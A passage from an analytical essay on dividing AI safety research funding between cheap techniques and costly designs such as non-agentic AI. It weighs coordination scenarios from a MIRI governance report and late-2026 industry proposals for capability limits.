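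With only two worlds, methods that moderately reduce performance tend to be lumped into one group or the other, but here they get far more than methods that greatly reduce it. The moderate methods might include a guardrail that slows agents somewhat, or a rule that models must reason in words people can read. Without that rule, models might reason more efficiently in internal numbers. In a slowdown, *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* suggests, developers could agree to keep readable reasoning and make up the lost performance with more computing power. The post calls the ability to absorb such losses a "payable safety tax" and considers it a better aim for a slowdown than extra years alone.

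### Four scenarios from MIRI

*we need breadth first ai safety plans*, a post on the EA Forum, argues for plans that cover several possible futures instead of describing one in detail. It calls *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a report by two MIRI researchers, the broadest plan so far. The report describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, rates the risk of each, and lists about 400 research questions.

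| Scenario | Risk of losing control of AI | Examples of the research it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them | Low | How to monitor AI chips; how to enforce a long moratorium |
| US National Project: the US government races for control of advanced AI | High | How to measure the US lead; which safety research to give to AI systems |
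| Light-Touch: companies develop AI with little interference | High | How to protect models from theft; how to reduce racing between companies |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries slow each other's projects with threats | Middling | How countries could sabotage a project; how to move to an agreement |

Barnett and Scher strongly prefer the first scenario and think the others carry an unacceptable risk. They expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, so they don't think Light-Touch can last. If they are right, a funder who assumes the present race will continue unchanged is also making a risky bet. But more government involvement could lead to a national race as easily as to a halt.

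Most of these questions concern governments, verification and security, as expected in a governance research agenda. This work competes with costly designs for funding but also makes them more valuable. With *B* = *A*, raising *p* from 10 to 20 percent raises the best share for costly designs from roughly 1 to 4 percent. It may therefore make sense to fund verification first, and more expensive technical research once an agreement looks likelier.

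A halt could also make it illegal to build a design that needs a lot of computing power. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many, so LawZero could not train a full-sized Scientist AI during the ban. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Non-agentic designs might be extremely valuable when a halt ended, but that could be decades away, which leaves plenty of time to work on the theory.

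Under Plan A, by contrast, companies keep building more capable systems at a limited pace, so they could start using a costly design within a few years. A funder who gives coordination a 20 percent chance should divide that estimate between a managed slowdown and a halt, because early research on costly designs is worth much more in a slowdown.

### Signs of coordination in late 2026

There are some signs that *p* has risen, though none is a binding commitment yet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes agreed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Constantin notes that it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Four days later, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in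 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with data on the company's own models and an offer to collaborate on shared measures. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, President Trump also said in November that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

Even a binding limit might not help non-agentic AI. OpenAI suggests measuring how well a model predicts text, which Kaplan points out does not depend on later reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep using reinforcement learning to improve its agents, while a company selling a pure predictor could not avoid the limit this way because it would apply to its product's main function. Limits based on several measures, which OpenAI's chief scientist has also suggested, could avoid this problem.

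### Which beliefs justify the present share

Costly designs of all kinds probably get 2 to 7 percent of technical safety work. In the first model, a share in that range is best if *pB*/*A* is between about 0.14 and 0.27. That corresponds to a 14 to 27 percent chance of coordination if the two kinds of research are equally valuable, 7 to 14 percent if research on costly designs is twice as valuable once the world coordinates, and 5 to 9 percent if it is three times as valuable.

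These beliefs are plausible. *AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. At 10 percent, the best share in the first table is between 1 and 8 percent, so the present share is roughly right. Someone who starts at 20 percent and doubts that cheap techniques will work should want two to four times the top of the present range. So should someone who thinks a working safe design would make an agreement much more likely.

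Choosing the wrong share loses much more value in some cases than in others. If *p* is 20 percent and *B* = *A*, any share between 2 and 7 percent achieves within 0.3 percent of the best possible result. If *p* is 50 percent and *B* = 2*A*, the same shares achieve 13 to 20 percent less than the best. For a funder who is unsure between these two cases, doubling the present share from 4 to 8 percent would therefore reduce the larger possible loss, and would lose less than 1 percent of the total value if the first case holds.

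Strictly non-agentic AI is harder to judge, because its share of about 1 percent is only part of the money for costly designs. Taken alone, that share is best if *pB*/*A* is about 0.1, as it is for someone who gives coordination a 10 percent chance and considers non-agentic designs about as valuable as cheap techniques. The share is too low for someone who accepts Bengio's case for trying several approaches and thinks his approach is the best alternative to the companies' own.

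These percentages describe the whole field, so an individual donor shouldn't copy them. If the field spends 4 percent on costly designs and a donor with 1 percent of the field's money thinks the right figure is 8 percent, the donor should give everything to costly designs. A donor who thinks the right figure is 2 percent should give them nothing. Large funders such as Coefficient Giving differ because their grants can change the whole field's share.
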